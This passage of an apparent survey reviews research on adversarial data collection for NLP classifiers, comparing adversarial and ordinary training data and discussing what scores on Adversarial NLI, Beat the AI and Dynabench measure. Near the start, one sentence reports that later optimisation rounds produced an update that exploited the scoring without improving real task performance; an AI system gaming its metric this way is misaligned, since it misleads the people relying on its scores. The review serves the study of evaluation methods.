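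If every round were still worth running, this rule would continue for at least 20 rounds on average before stopping by mistake. A higher threshold makes such mistakes rarer but delays stopping once progress has ended. To choose which version to keep, the rule finds the most successful series of bets, treats the round in which that series began as the point where worthwhile progress ended, and returns the version from just before that round.

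On SearchQA, a question-answering test, the rule stopped after 4 of a planned 40 rounds and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43 percent on unseen questions, against 82.00 percent for the version chosen after all 40 rounds, and stopping early used 91.6 percent fewer tokens. Across the three main tests, the reduction ranged from 48.4 to 91.6 percent. In one test, later rounds produced an update that exploited the scoring without improving performance on the task, and the rule stopped before reaching it.

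To use the rule for a classifier, the validation tasks would need to be chosen carefully. If they are all ordinary inputs, they will contain few examples of any blind spot, and a round that fixes a rare but serious weakness will look like no progress. Including decoys held back from earlier rounds would show these gains, as well as when a new classifier has started repeating old mistakes.

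## How training on adversarial data compares with training on ordinary data

Even if a classifier improves with every round of adversarial collection, the same number of ordinary examples might have improved it more. To find out, researchers have to collect both kinds of data from similar writers and train on sets of similar size. Two studies from 2021 did this, with crowdworkers as challengers and models that are now far out of date. In one, models trained on adversarial data usually did worse on tests from other sources. In the other, ordinary data gave better results for the first few rounds, and adversarial data gave better results after that.

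### Random assignment of writers

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA (another language model), or to write ordinary questions without seeing a model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better writers. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, wrote five questions for each passage they saw, and marked the answers in the text. Writers earned 75 cents per passage, and those who faced a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

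The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 50,000 questions per group. Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. If three of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled BERT, those three went into a fooling set. Three of the same five, chosen at random whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into a random set. Three randomly chosen questions from the group without a model went into an ordinary set. Each set for BERT had about 11,300 training questions.

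The table shows the percentage of questions for which RoBERTa's answer exactly matched the correct one after training on each set. The test questions in the first three rows come from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). The question writers had tried to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an older model named BiDAF.

| Test questions | Fooling set | Random set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
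| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Ordinary questions from the same study | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Average of 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training RoBERTa on the fooling set instead of ordinary questions raised its scores on the three adversarial tests by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. (The paper's text gives the last two gains as 9.3 and 6.2, which don't match its table.) But training on the ordinary questions gave higher scores on 11 of the 12 outside datasets, which include trivia, news stories, school exams and biomedical papers. The exception was DROP, which has many questions about numbers and comparisons, and whose question writers also tried to fool a model.

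BERT scored higher on all 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. Its average score was 33.2 percent after training on ordinary questions and 23.4 percent after training on adversarial ones. Training on adversarial questions did not always help on adversarial tests either, since ELECTRA did no better on those tests when trained on questions people had written to fool it than when trained on ordinary questions.

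### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The fooling set differs from the ordinary set in two ways. Its writers were trying to fool a model, and the researchers kept only the questions that did. The random set lets us separate the effects of these differences, because its writers were also trying to fool a model, but the researchers kept both questions that fooled it and questions that didn't.

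On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, switching from the ordinary set to the random set raised the score by 8.5 points, and switching from the random set to the fooling set added only 0.6. On the outside datasets, the same two changes lowered the average by 1.3 and 4.6 points. So nearly all of the benefit came from how people wrote when they were trying to fool a model, and most of the harm came from discarding their failed attempts. The random and fooling sets also overlap. BERT got about half or more of the adversarial questions on these passages wrong, so a large share of the random set had fooled it too. The study doesn't show whether a set of only failed attempts would have done better still or lost the benefit.

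Questions that fooled the model make worse training data partly because they cover a narrower range. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooling set. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159. BERT was probably good at dates and people, so writers who could see its answers moved on to other subjects. Keeping only the questions that fooled it then removed many of the remaining "when" and "who" questions, which left fewer to learn from. Questions that needed numerical reasoning became more common, from 7 in a sample of 100 ordinary questions to 18 in the random set and 11 in the fooling set, which would help to explain the better scores on DROP.

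Wrong labels are another likely reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20 percent of the checked questions were wrong, but a fairly careful writer's occasional bad question could survive. A model tends to be marked wrong on such questions, so they would be more common in the fooling set than in the random one. The paper doesn't report error rates for the finished sets, so this is a guess.

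### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round of data collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if developers continued for years. Testing this on a full-sized task would have been too expensive, so they used one small enough for a model to improve quickly. The task was natural language inference with two labels, where a hypothesis either follows from the premise or doesn't. It used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books on subjects such as yellow fever experiments and the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday.

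Three separate groups of crowdworkers each wrote 11,000 hypotheses about the paragraphs, 550 in each of 20 rounds. One group saw no model. Another faced a fixed RoBERTa model. The last faced a model that began as the same RoBERTa but was trained further after each round on all the examples the group had written so far. Writers who faced a model earned a bonus for each example that fooled it and passed the label check.

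The label check was much stricter than in the question-answering study. At least three other workers labeled every hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If all three agreed, the example stayed. If not, two more labeled it, and it stayed only if four of the five agreed. Wallace and colleagues also removed any example that more than one worker had flagged as spam or badly written. These checks left 7,684 examples from the group without a model, 7,102 from the group with the fixed model and 6,911 from the group with the updated one.

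For the main test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. They aimed to cover many kinds of reasoning and were not trying to fool a model. Fifteen crowdworkers then labeled each hypothesis, and Wallace and colleagues dropped 21 for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended label.

Over the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the highest accuracy on this test. Its gains then flattened, while the adversarial groups' data kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the best model trained on data from the updated-model group reached 84.4 percent. It made 26 percent fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model reached about 79 percent. Data from the fixed-model group gave results between these two, and all three differences between the groups were statistically significant.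 People averaged 93.2 percent.

Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off. They therefore can't show whether the updated model would eventually have caught up with people or stalled. Shirali and colleagues' lower bound of order ε² allows for stalling.

### What the writers did differently

Wallace and colleagues compared samples of 6,911 examples from each group:

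| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
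| Share of high-overlap examples that follow from the premise | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The similarity score counts shared word sequences, so a lower score means more variety. The last row covers hypotheses that share over 90 percent of their words with the premise. If most of these follow from the premise, a model can learn to use shared words as a sign that a hypothesis follows. HANS was built to expose this shortcut.

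The evidence for greater variety is modest. Hypotheses written against the updated model contained only 10 percent more distinct two-word sequences than ordinary ones, and they were 20 percent longer, so some extra vocabulary is to be expected. The similarity score is better evidence. By that measure, examples written against the updated model were more varied than ordinary ones, but those written against the fixed model were not, perhaps because a trick that worked once kept working. Crowdworkers fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout. They fooled the updated model less often as collection went on, and the sentences they wrote against it became steadily more complex in structure.

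The figures for annotation artifacts also need to be corrected for guessing. A model that always guessed the more common label would score 58.5 percent on the ordinary data and 54.6 percent on the updated model's data. The hypothesis-only model beat guessing by about 17 points on the ordinary data and 15 on the updated model's data, so the two datasets differ less than the raw scores suggest. On the fixed model's data, it beat guessing by 13 points. Adversarial writing reduced this kind of artifact but left most of it.

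### The strength of the model in the loop

In the 2020 *Beat the AI* project, Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions to fool one of three models, BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. BiDAF was older and, unlike the other two, had not been pretrained on large amounts of text. On SQuAD, a large set of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages, BiDAF had a word-overlap score of 77.5, BERT 90.3 and RoBERTa 93.6. Writers fooled BiDAF 59.4 percent of the time, BERT 47.1 percent and RoBERTa 44.0 percent. The researchers kept only the questions that fooled the model and collected 12,000 against each one, including 10,000 for training.

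As the models got stronger, the questions written against them became less like ordinary ones. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 percent of SQuAD questions, compared with 8 percent of those written against BiDAF. The questions also became harder for people. Their word-overlap scores fell from 78.5 on the test written against BiDAF to 76.9 on the one written against BERT and 73.7 on the one written against RoBERTa.

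Bartolo and colleagues then trained new copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. The SQuAD questions were about the same passages as the adversarial ones, but different people had written them years earlier. The table gives word-overlap scores. Natural Questions is a dataset of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
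|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Questions written against the weakest model were the best training data for most of the tests. Training on them lowered the SQuAD score by less than three points and raised the Natural Questions score by four. On test questions written against RoBERTa, they worked nearly as well as training questions written against that same model. Scores on both ordinary test sets, SQuAD and Natural Questions, fell when the training questions were written against stronger models.

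Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions had drifted further from the SQuAD distribution. Bad questions may have contributed too. Up to three other people tried to answer each validation and test question. None of them gave the writer's answer for 12 percent of the questions written against BiDAF, 15 percent for BERT and 17 percent for RoBERTa. The researchers removed those questions, but they didn't check the training questions individually, so the training sets probably contain similar shares of such questions.

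### Whether the data is useful to other models

Developers replace their models often, so adversarial examples are more useful if they also help models other than the one people wrote them against. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa learned a great deal from questions written against the much weaker BiDAF. However, training BiDAF itself on any of the adversarial sets lowered its SQuAD score from 54.3 to about 20 and barely improved its scores on the adversarial tests. A model may need a certain level of ability before it can learn from hard examples.

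Some adversarial questions fool only the copy of the model they were written against. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. BERT's validation set contained only questions the original model had answered incorrectly, but the retrained copies got 19.7 percent of them exactly right. The figures were 15.7 percent for RoBERTa and 10.7 percent for BiDAF. The researchers suggest having writers face several models at once, so that fewer examples depend on one model's particular weaknesses.

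Wallace and colleagues also tested the data on ALBERT, a newer model not used in collecting it. After training on the standard inference datasets, ALBERT scored 69.1 percent on the expert test. Further training on the new data raised this to 83.1 percent with ordinary examples, 84.6 percent with examples written against the fixed model and 85.8 percent with examples written against the updated one. The ranking was the same as for RoBERTa, but the gap between the updated model's data and ordinary data was 2.7 points, about half the gap for RoBERTa. Part of the advantage therefore seems to have been specific to the model under attack.

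### Why the two studies disagree

Kaushik and colleagues may have stopped too soon, since ordinary data was also ahead early on in Wallace and colleagues' study. But the number of rounds can't fully explain the difference between their results, because the group in Wallace and colleagues' study that faced the fixed model in effect did one very long round, and its data still beat ordinary data by the end.

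The amount of data per passage may matter more. Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had about three questions for each passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 examples for each. With so many examples, a model has probably learned the easy cases, and another easy one adds little. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found this pattern when they deleted examples from existing datasets. Keeping the hard examples worked best when they started with plenty of data, and keeping the easy ones worked best when they started with little. Their theory for a simple classifier predicted this switch, and a larger network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs showed it too. Easy examples teach a model roughly where the boundary between classes lies, and hard ones then help refine it.

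Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derived a sharper version for linear models. If there are N features and far more than N training examples, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples, those closest to the boundary. With 40 features and 4,000 examples, that means keeping 80. For P examples and a squared-error loss, error shrinks in proportion to N/P with the best selection, compared with √(N/P) when the model trains on everything. Four times as much data therefore cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. When there are fewer examples than features, it is better to keep the easier ones, or all the examples if the measure of difficulty is unreliable.

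This theory plausibly explains why ordinary data gave better results at first, but it concerns choosing from a large pool of correctly labeled examples. People who write adversarial questions don't choose from a pool, and their questions can be hard because they are unusual or wrong. The theory also doesn't easily explain why training on the questions written against BiDAF, with only about four per passage, did so little harm on SQuAD and helped on Natural Questions.

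The choice of test explains more of the disagreement. Wallace and colleagues' expert test takes its premises from the same ten paragraphs as the training data. They also tried their final models on HANS and part of the MNLI test set, which have other premises. There, the models from all three groups were about as accurate as a model trained on none of the new data. After twenty rounds, RoBERTa reasoned better about the ten paragraphs, but there was no sign that it had improved at inference in general. Neither study found a dependable benefit on inputs from elsewhere. On new, non-adversarial examples of the same kind as the training data, Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data hurt, while Wallace and colleagues found that it helped once there was enough of it.

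Mixing in ordinary data changes the results in a more specific way. Kaushik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on their new questions together with 23,100 existing ones from Natural Questions, and measured exact matches:

| Training data | Written to fool RoBERTa | Same kind as the existing data | Average of 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data alone | 15.7 | 73.5 | 46.6 |
| With the fooling set | 25.2 | 72.6 | 42.2 |
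| With the random set | 24.6 | 72.8 | 47.0 |
| With the ordinary set | 16.1 | 73.0 | 47.7 |

Mixing protected the model's performance on the kind of question that was mixed in, but adding the fooling set still lowered the outside average by more than four points. Similarly, when Bartolo and colleagues combined adversarial questions with all of SQuAD in *Beat the AI*, the loss on SQuAD disappeared, and the questions written against RoBERTa became the most useful addition for all three adversarial tests. They did not report how the mixture did on other ordinary questions. The random set is the best compromise in the table because it brought nearly all of the gain on adversarial questions and barely changed the outside average.

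Strict label checking may also have helped adversarial data in Wallace and colleagues' study, because it removed many of the disputed examples that a search for errors produces. No experiment has varied only the label checking, so its share of the difference is unknown.

### What an adversarial example costs

Wallace and colleagues estimate that an adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. Kiela and colleagues' estimates had the same ratio. Wallace and colleagues consider the extra money well spent, since a few adversarial examples helped more than many ordinary ones, but this applies once ordinary data has stopped helping. On a small budget, each ordinary example helped more than an adversarial one, and its lower price makes it an even better choice.

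Adversarial data costs far more if the developer discards the questions that don't fool the model. Kaushik and colleagues paid writers 15 cents for an ordinary question. If a quarter of a writer's attempts fool the model, which is close to the rate for BERT, each question that fools it costs four payments of 15 cents plus the 15-cent bonus, or 75 cents. A developer who keeps every question pays less than 19 cents for each and, according to the study's results, gets better training data for most purposes.

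Writers also take longer to fool stronger models. In *Beat the AI*, a task of up to five successful questions took an average of 9 minutes against BiDAF and 11 to 12 minutes against the two stronger models. The project paid writers $2 per task, and its 36,000 questions cost about $27,000, or 75 cents each, including training and checks.

Against newer models, human writers also seem to produce more bad questions. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, ran a competition in which people wrote trivia questions to stump machines, including ChatGPT. Of the questions from experienced trivia writers, 57 percent were acceptable, compared with 38 percent of those from college students. Many of the rest were too vague for anyone to answer. In the final contest, 73 of the 184 questions stumped every human team and every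 machine.

### Machine challengers and newer data

A language model can write candidates very cheaply, which removes most of the price difference. The evidence that machine-written hard examples make better training data is encouraging but not well controlled. *WANLI* (2022) describes a dataset of inference examples that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled. The researchers started from MNLI examples on which a classifier's confidence had fluctuated during training, had GPT-3 write similar ones, and kept the half on which the classifier's predictions varied most. This method selects examples the classifier is uncertain about, whereas challengers are normally used to find its mistakes.

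RoBERTa trained on these 103,000 examples did better on every test than RoBERTa trained on all 393,000 examples of MNLI, including HANS, where it scored 89.3 percent against 78.1. For a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced part of MNLI with other data and kept the total at 393,000 examples. Accuracy on HANS rose from 78.1 to 79.9 percent with the human-written Adversarial NLI and to 83.1 percent with the GPT-3 examples. On a broad hand-written diagnostic test, accuracy fell from 68.5 to 67.8 percent with Adversarial NLI and rose to 71.0 percent with the GPT-3 examples. The two additions differ in who wrote them, how many examples they contain and how the researchers selected them, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

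*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports on training a classifier on examples that a language model had altered to change the correct label. The classifier's average error rate across six kinds of alteration fell from 16.8 to 9.4 percent on one set of such examples, but only from 15.0 to 12.1 percent on a newer set. These figures don't show how the same number of ordinary examples would have affected the error rate.

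The same limitation applies to *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), in which Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider collected about 11,000 German examples to improve a hate-speech classifier. The classifier's scores rose by 18 to 20 points on their own test and on HateCheck, an independent set of test cases, but fell slightly on ordinary web posts. They had no group writing ordinary examples, but they compared four ways of finding adversarial ones. People invented examples freely, checked machine translations of English examples, checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged, or edited existing examples until the label changed.

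Training on 800 examples from a single source changed accuracy on HateCheck by anywhere from a 2.1-point drop to a 2.8-point gain. Training on 800 examples drawn from all four sources raised it by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 12.2 points for the full training set of 7,701. One reason is that each source had its own bias. For example, nearly three quarters of the translated examples were hateful, and training on them alone made the classifier worse at recognizing harmless messages. The variety of adversarial data can therefore matter more than the amount, so relying on a single machine challenger can be risky.

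We know of no controlled comparison from 2024 to 2026 between a current language model's adversarial examples and an equal number of its ordinary ones, though some may exist. The closest is Hartvigsen and colleagues' small comparison of steered and unsteered statements, in which neither was consistently better. There also seems to be no machine-generated version of the random set. Such a set would show whether developers should keep candidates that a challenger wrote to fool the classifier but that the classifier got right.

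## What a score on an adversarial test set measures

Developers can use decoys to test a classifier as well as to train it. The resulting score looks like ordinary accuracy, but it depends heavily on which model the challenger was trying to fool. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- Target error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong on the target distribution.
- Adversarial test error is the share it gets wrong on examples that someone kept because a model, perhaps a different one, had failed on them.
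- Search effort is the work a challenger has to do to find a failure, in attempts, time or money. The fooling rate is one measure of it. At a rate of 10 percent, a failure takes ten valid attempts on average.

### What each quantity can show

Only target error predicts how often the classifier will be wrong in use. Because it is an average, it can still hide a blind spot, and it goes out of date when people start sending different messages.

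When people are trying to get past a classifier, the effort it takes them to find misses is more informative than the miss rate. Suppose filters A and B each miss 1 percent of real threats. Filter A misses every threat that contains a certain phrase, while B's misses follow no pattern. Someone who discovers the phrase can get past A every time, but has to write about 100 new threats for each one that gets past B.

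Error on an adversarial test set is hard to interpret because it depends on which classifier's mistakes were used to build the set. If two threat classifiers, A and B, never miss the same threat, a test made of A's misses gives A a score of zero and B a score of 100 percent. A test made of B's misses gives the opposite result, and neither test shows which classifier is better. Real classifiers share many failures, so their scores are less extreme, but the test is still biased against the classifier whose misses it contains.

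A confirmed failure proves that the classifier can go wrong, and repeated failures on one kind of input are good evidence of a blind spot. But these failures don't show how common that kind of input is. If five hundred sarcastic threats fool a filter, sarcastic threats could still make up a fifth of real threats or one in a million. Reweighting the fooling rate can correct for this only if the developer knows how the challenger's output differs from real inputs.

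A search that finds no errors is even weaker evidence. Suppose a classifier misses every polite threat, and one in 5,000 of the challenger's messages is a polite threat. After 1,000 messages, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them is a polite threat. If the 1,000 messages were instead a random sample of real messages, finding no errors would suggest an error rate below about 0.3 percent.

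### Adversarial NLI and its three rounds

Nie and colleagues designed Adversarial NLI as a test that would get harder as models improved. A crowdworker was given a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit them, and then saw the probability the model gave to each label. The worker kept trying until the model was wrong, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. The test sets contain 3,200 examples, all confirmed model errors, and some come from workers whose writing was not in the training data.

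The first round targeted BERT. For each later round, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa on ordinary data and the earlier rounds' examples, then picked one at random as the target for each attempt. The third round added passages from news, fiction, speech and other sources to those from Wikipedia.

| Round | Target | Confirmed errors, as a share of all examples | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
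|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa, retrained | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s |

Fooling the models generally became harder, but the table also shows that these measures depend on the setup. The error rate rose slightly in the third round, even though the model had more training, because the new passages gave writers more material. The rate fell when only Wikipedia passages were counted. Raising the limit from five tries to ten probably also explains part of the increase in average tries after the first round.

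The next table gives accuracy on MNLI and on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33 percent. "Ordinary" means training on SNLI and MNLI only. "All" adds the three adversarial rounds and a fact-checking dataset.

| Model and training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
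| BERT, all | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, all | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, all | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored zero on the first test set because the set contains only examples that this copy of BERT got wrong. With ordinary training, RoBERTa did better than BERT on MNLI but worse on the two rounds of examples that people wrote to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which nobody had attacked, did best on those two rounds after training on all the data.

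Selecting test examples that fool a model can make useful training look harmful. Adding the first round's examples to RoBERTa's training raised its score on that round from 54.0 to 68.7 percent, but lowered its score on the second from 24.2 to 19.3 percent. The second round's writers had been attacking this improved version, so the test consisted of examples it got wrong.

Adversarial writing also did not remove every cue. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but given only the hypotheses scored 46.3 and 42.8 percent on the last two rounds, barely below the model that was also given the premises. Nie and colleagues concluded that those test sets were too hard for the models available at the time.

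### Where scores stand now

Progress on Adversarial NLI was slow at first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that its smaller models performed at chance and that, on round 3, the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model three times the size of the largest GPT-3 model reached only 39.7 percent on round 2. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that the test was still challenging for Llama 3.1 405B.

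Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models that had not been trained for the task. Averaged over the three rounds, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2 percent and GPT-4o 71.4, compared with 56.1 for a RoBERTa model trained on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7 scored 77.9 percent on a smaller sample. Grok was the only model that reasoned before answering, and the researchers did not test the strongest models available, so the best current scores are probably higher.

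*Beat the AI* is a question-answering test that people wrote against three older models. In *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), the best of six small and mid-sized models had a word-overlap score of 68.5 on this test when its prompt included 48 worked examples. People had scored 74 to 79 on the test's three parts.

A model that scores 75 percent on Adversarial NLI may get far fewer than a quarter of ordinary inferences wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had language models write new examples without the best-known hypothesis cues. All eight models they tested scored between 93 and 98 percent on the 148 examples that human checkers approved. These examples may be unusually easy, since the researchers dropped any with a disputed label, but the gap from 75 percent is large.

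Difficulty also depends on which model is tested. Grok 4.7 did better on Adversarial NLI than on the ordinary examples in MNLI, where it scored 71.8 percent. This result comes from one model and 400 examples per task, so it could be an exception, but an example that fooled RoBERTa in 2019 isn't necessarily hard for a very different model.

Adversarial NLI has an advantage over MNLI as a test of inference. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, the models that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on Adversarial NLI. A person couldn't solve many of the examples without the nouns, so much of the MNLI score must come from cues in the remaining words.

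### Dynabench

Facebook AI, now Meta AI, launched Dynabench in September 2020 to run this kind of collection continuously on a public website. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) pointed out that models were reaching human performance on fixed tests more and more quickly, taking about 18 years on MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, six years on ImageNet and one year on GLUE, a set of language tasks. It proposed that the real measure of a model should be its error rate when people interact with it. It also compared a fixed test to an exam that a student can pass by memorizing facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions.

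Kiela and colleagues added that the worst case matters more than the average for a system in critical use. Their main measure was the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples, which came to 33 percent for natural language inference, 34 for question answering, 35 for judging whether a text is favorable, and 44 for hate speech. This measure differs slightly from the fooling rate, which leaves out invalid examples.

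Kiela and colleagues noted that these rates can't be used to rank the tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. The rate for a single task also depends on how researchers count. Nearly all of the 170,294 inference examples appear to come from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported a rate of 9.5 percent, presumably using a different denominator.

The launch announcement's claim that the process "cannot saturate" holds only while challengers can still find mistakes. If people can rarely fool any of the leading models, the fooling rate will be close to zero for all of them and will no longer show which is better.

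Facebook AI (2021) later let anyone set up a task on Dynabench, which had by then collected 400,000 raw examples. When MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, took over the platform, it counted over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. MLCommons has since put Dynabench and a data-quality project under one working group. According to its undated page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, the group plans three new tasks a year, but its goals also include finding a sustainable funding model.

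### The objection that a different model can look like a better one

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting current models' failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. They objected that selecting failures leaves out of the test whatever the target model already does well, including skills that the task requires, so a later model could lose one of those skills without any effect on its score.

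Their other objection is about incentives. A new model can score high by making fewer errors than the target model or just by making different ones, as with filters A and B. Researchers could exploit this by avoiding the target model's training data, which would make the new model's mistakes less likely to match the target's.

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of target model matters. They used AFLite to filter the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, with each of 18 models in turn as the filter. They trained AFLite's linear classifiers only on training examples, then deleted the validation examples that were easy for those classifiers. They then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

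Stronger filters generally produced lower scores for every model. Most models scored 80 to 90 percent on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. The rankings also changed from filter to filter. On the two inference datasets, strong filters left nearly all the models between 35 and 45 percent. If eighteen models are spread over ten points, the average gap between neighboring models is about 0.6 points. The standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points with 1,000 examples, so much of the change in rankings could be noise. On the common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order was unstable.

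When the filter and the tested model were based on the same pretrained model, almost every tested model ranked several places lower than on the full set, and none ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. The result supports Bowman and Dahl's concern about models that are merely different from the filter, although the experiment didn't measure which skills the filters had removed.

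There is less evidence about tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, while most other models scored near chance. But human writers had targeted only two of the 18 models in the study. Phang and colleagues concluded that adversarial tests can still be useful. They recommended testing many models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model it was built against.

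### How defenders of the method reply

Kiela and colleagues' main answer is to put several models in the loop, preferably with different designs. They used two for the fourth round of inference data on Dynabench. In the earlier example, if half the test items were A's misses and half were B's, each filter would score 50 percent, which correctly shows a tie. But a filter C with entirely different misses would still score 100 percent. Kiela and colleagues accept that no one can account for future models in advance, but they assume that a group of good existing models is a reasonable substitute.

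Using several copies of one model to collect a test set isn't enough to keep the set from being especially hard for that model. Nie and colleagues used multiple copies of RoBERTa so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of just one, but RoBERTa still did worse than BERT on the resulting tests, evidently because the copies shared many weaknesses.

Replacing the target model after each round also spreads the disadvantage over more models, as long as the old rounds stay in use. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every round, perhaps with more weight on recent ones, and on any good static test set. They compare this to software testing, where developers keep old tests when they add new ones. The static sets would restore the coverage that adversarial selection removes. To make the adversarial examples more natural, some writers on the platform edited sentences from real reviews, which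 produced more varied examples than starting from a blank page.

Bowman and Dahl similarly propose keeping ordinary tests for regular use and adding occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. Such a competition measures search effort directly, and it is fair to models with unusual mistakes because challengers attack each system from scratch.

### Static and dynamic tests as measuring instruments

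A test is saturated when the leading models' scores, often above 90 percent, are too close to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found more saturation among older ones and less among those with more test items or expert-chosen questions. Adversarial NLI has lasted fairly well by this standard, since Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still score 20 points apart after seven years. Scores on HellaSwag passed 95 percent in four years.

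Harder tests also need fewer examples to detect an improvement. Raising accuracy from 80 to 81 percent removes the same share of errors as raising it from 98 to 98.1 percent, but the smaller difference takes much more data to detect. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at two orders of magnitude. The standard calculation for comparing two percentages gives a factor of about 12, which is still a strong reason to want harder tests.

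Static tests are better for comparing models over time, since scores from 2019 and 2026 are based on the same questions. Fooling rates from different years also depend on who the challengers were, how much they were paid and which passages they had. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine-translation researchers already use new test sets each year and don't compare scores across them. Comparison over time is also a problem for newer designs such as *Agent Island* (2026), in which models compete against one another in games, so the opposition gets stronger as models improve. A developer can still compare old and new models by running both on each new test, if the old ones are still available.

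Static tests are also more exposed to contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exactly reproduced a missing answer option in 57 percent of attempts on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that researchers can sometimes detect contamination but can't undo it.

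Contamination may not have affected Adversarial NLI much. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched one public collection of training text and found over 70 percent of the Wikipedia passages from the first two rounds, but only 1 to 4 percent of the long hypotheses. They could not check the training data of most of the models they tested.

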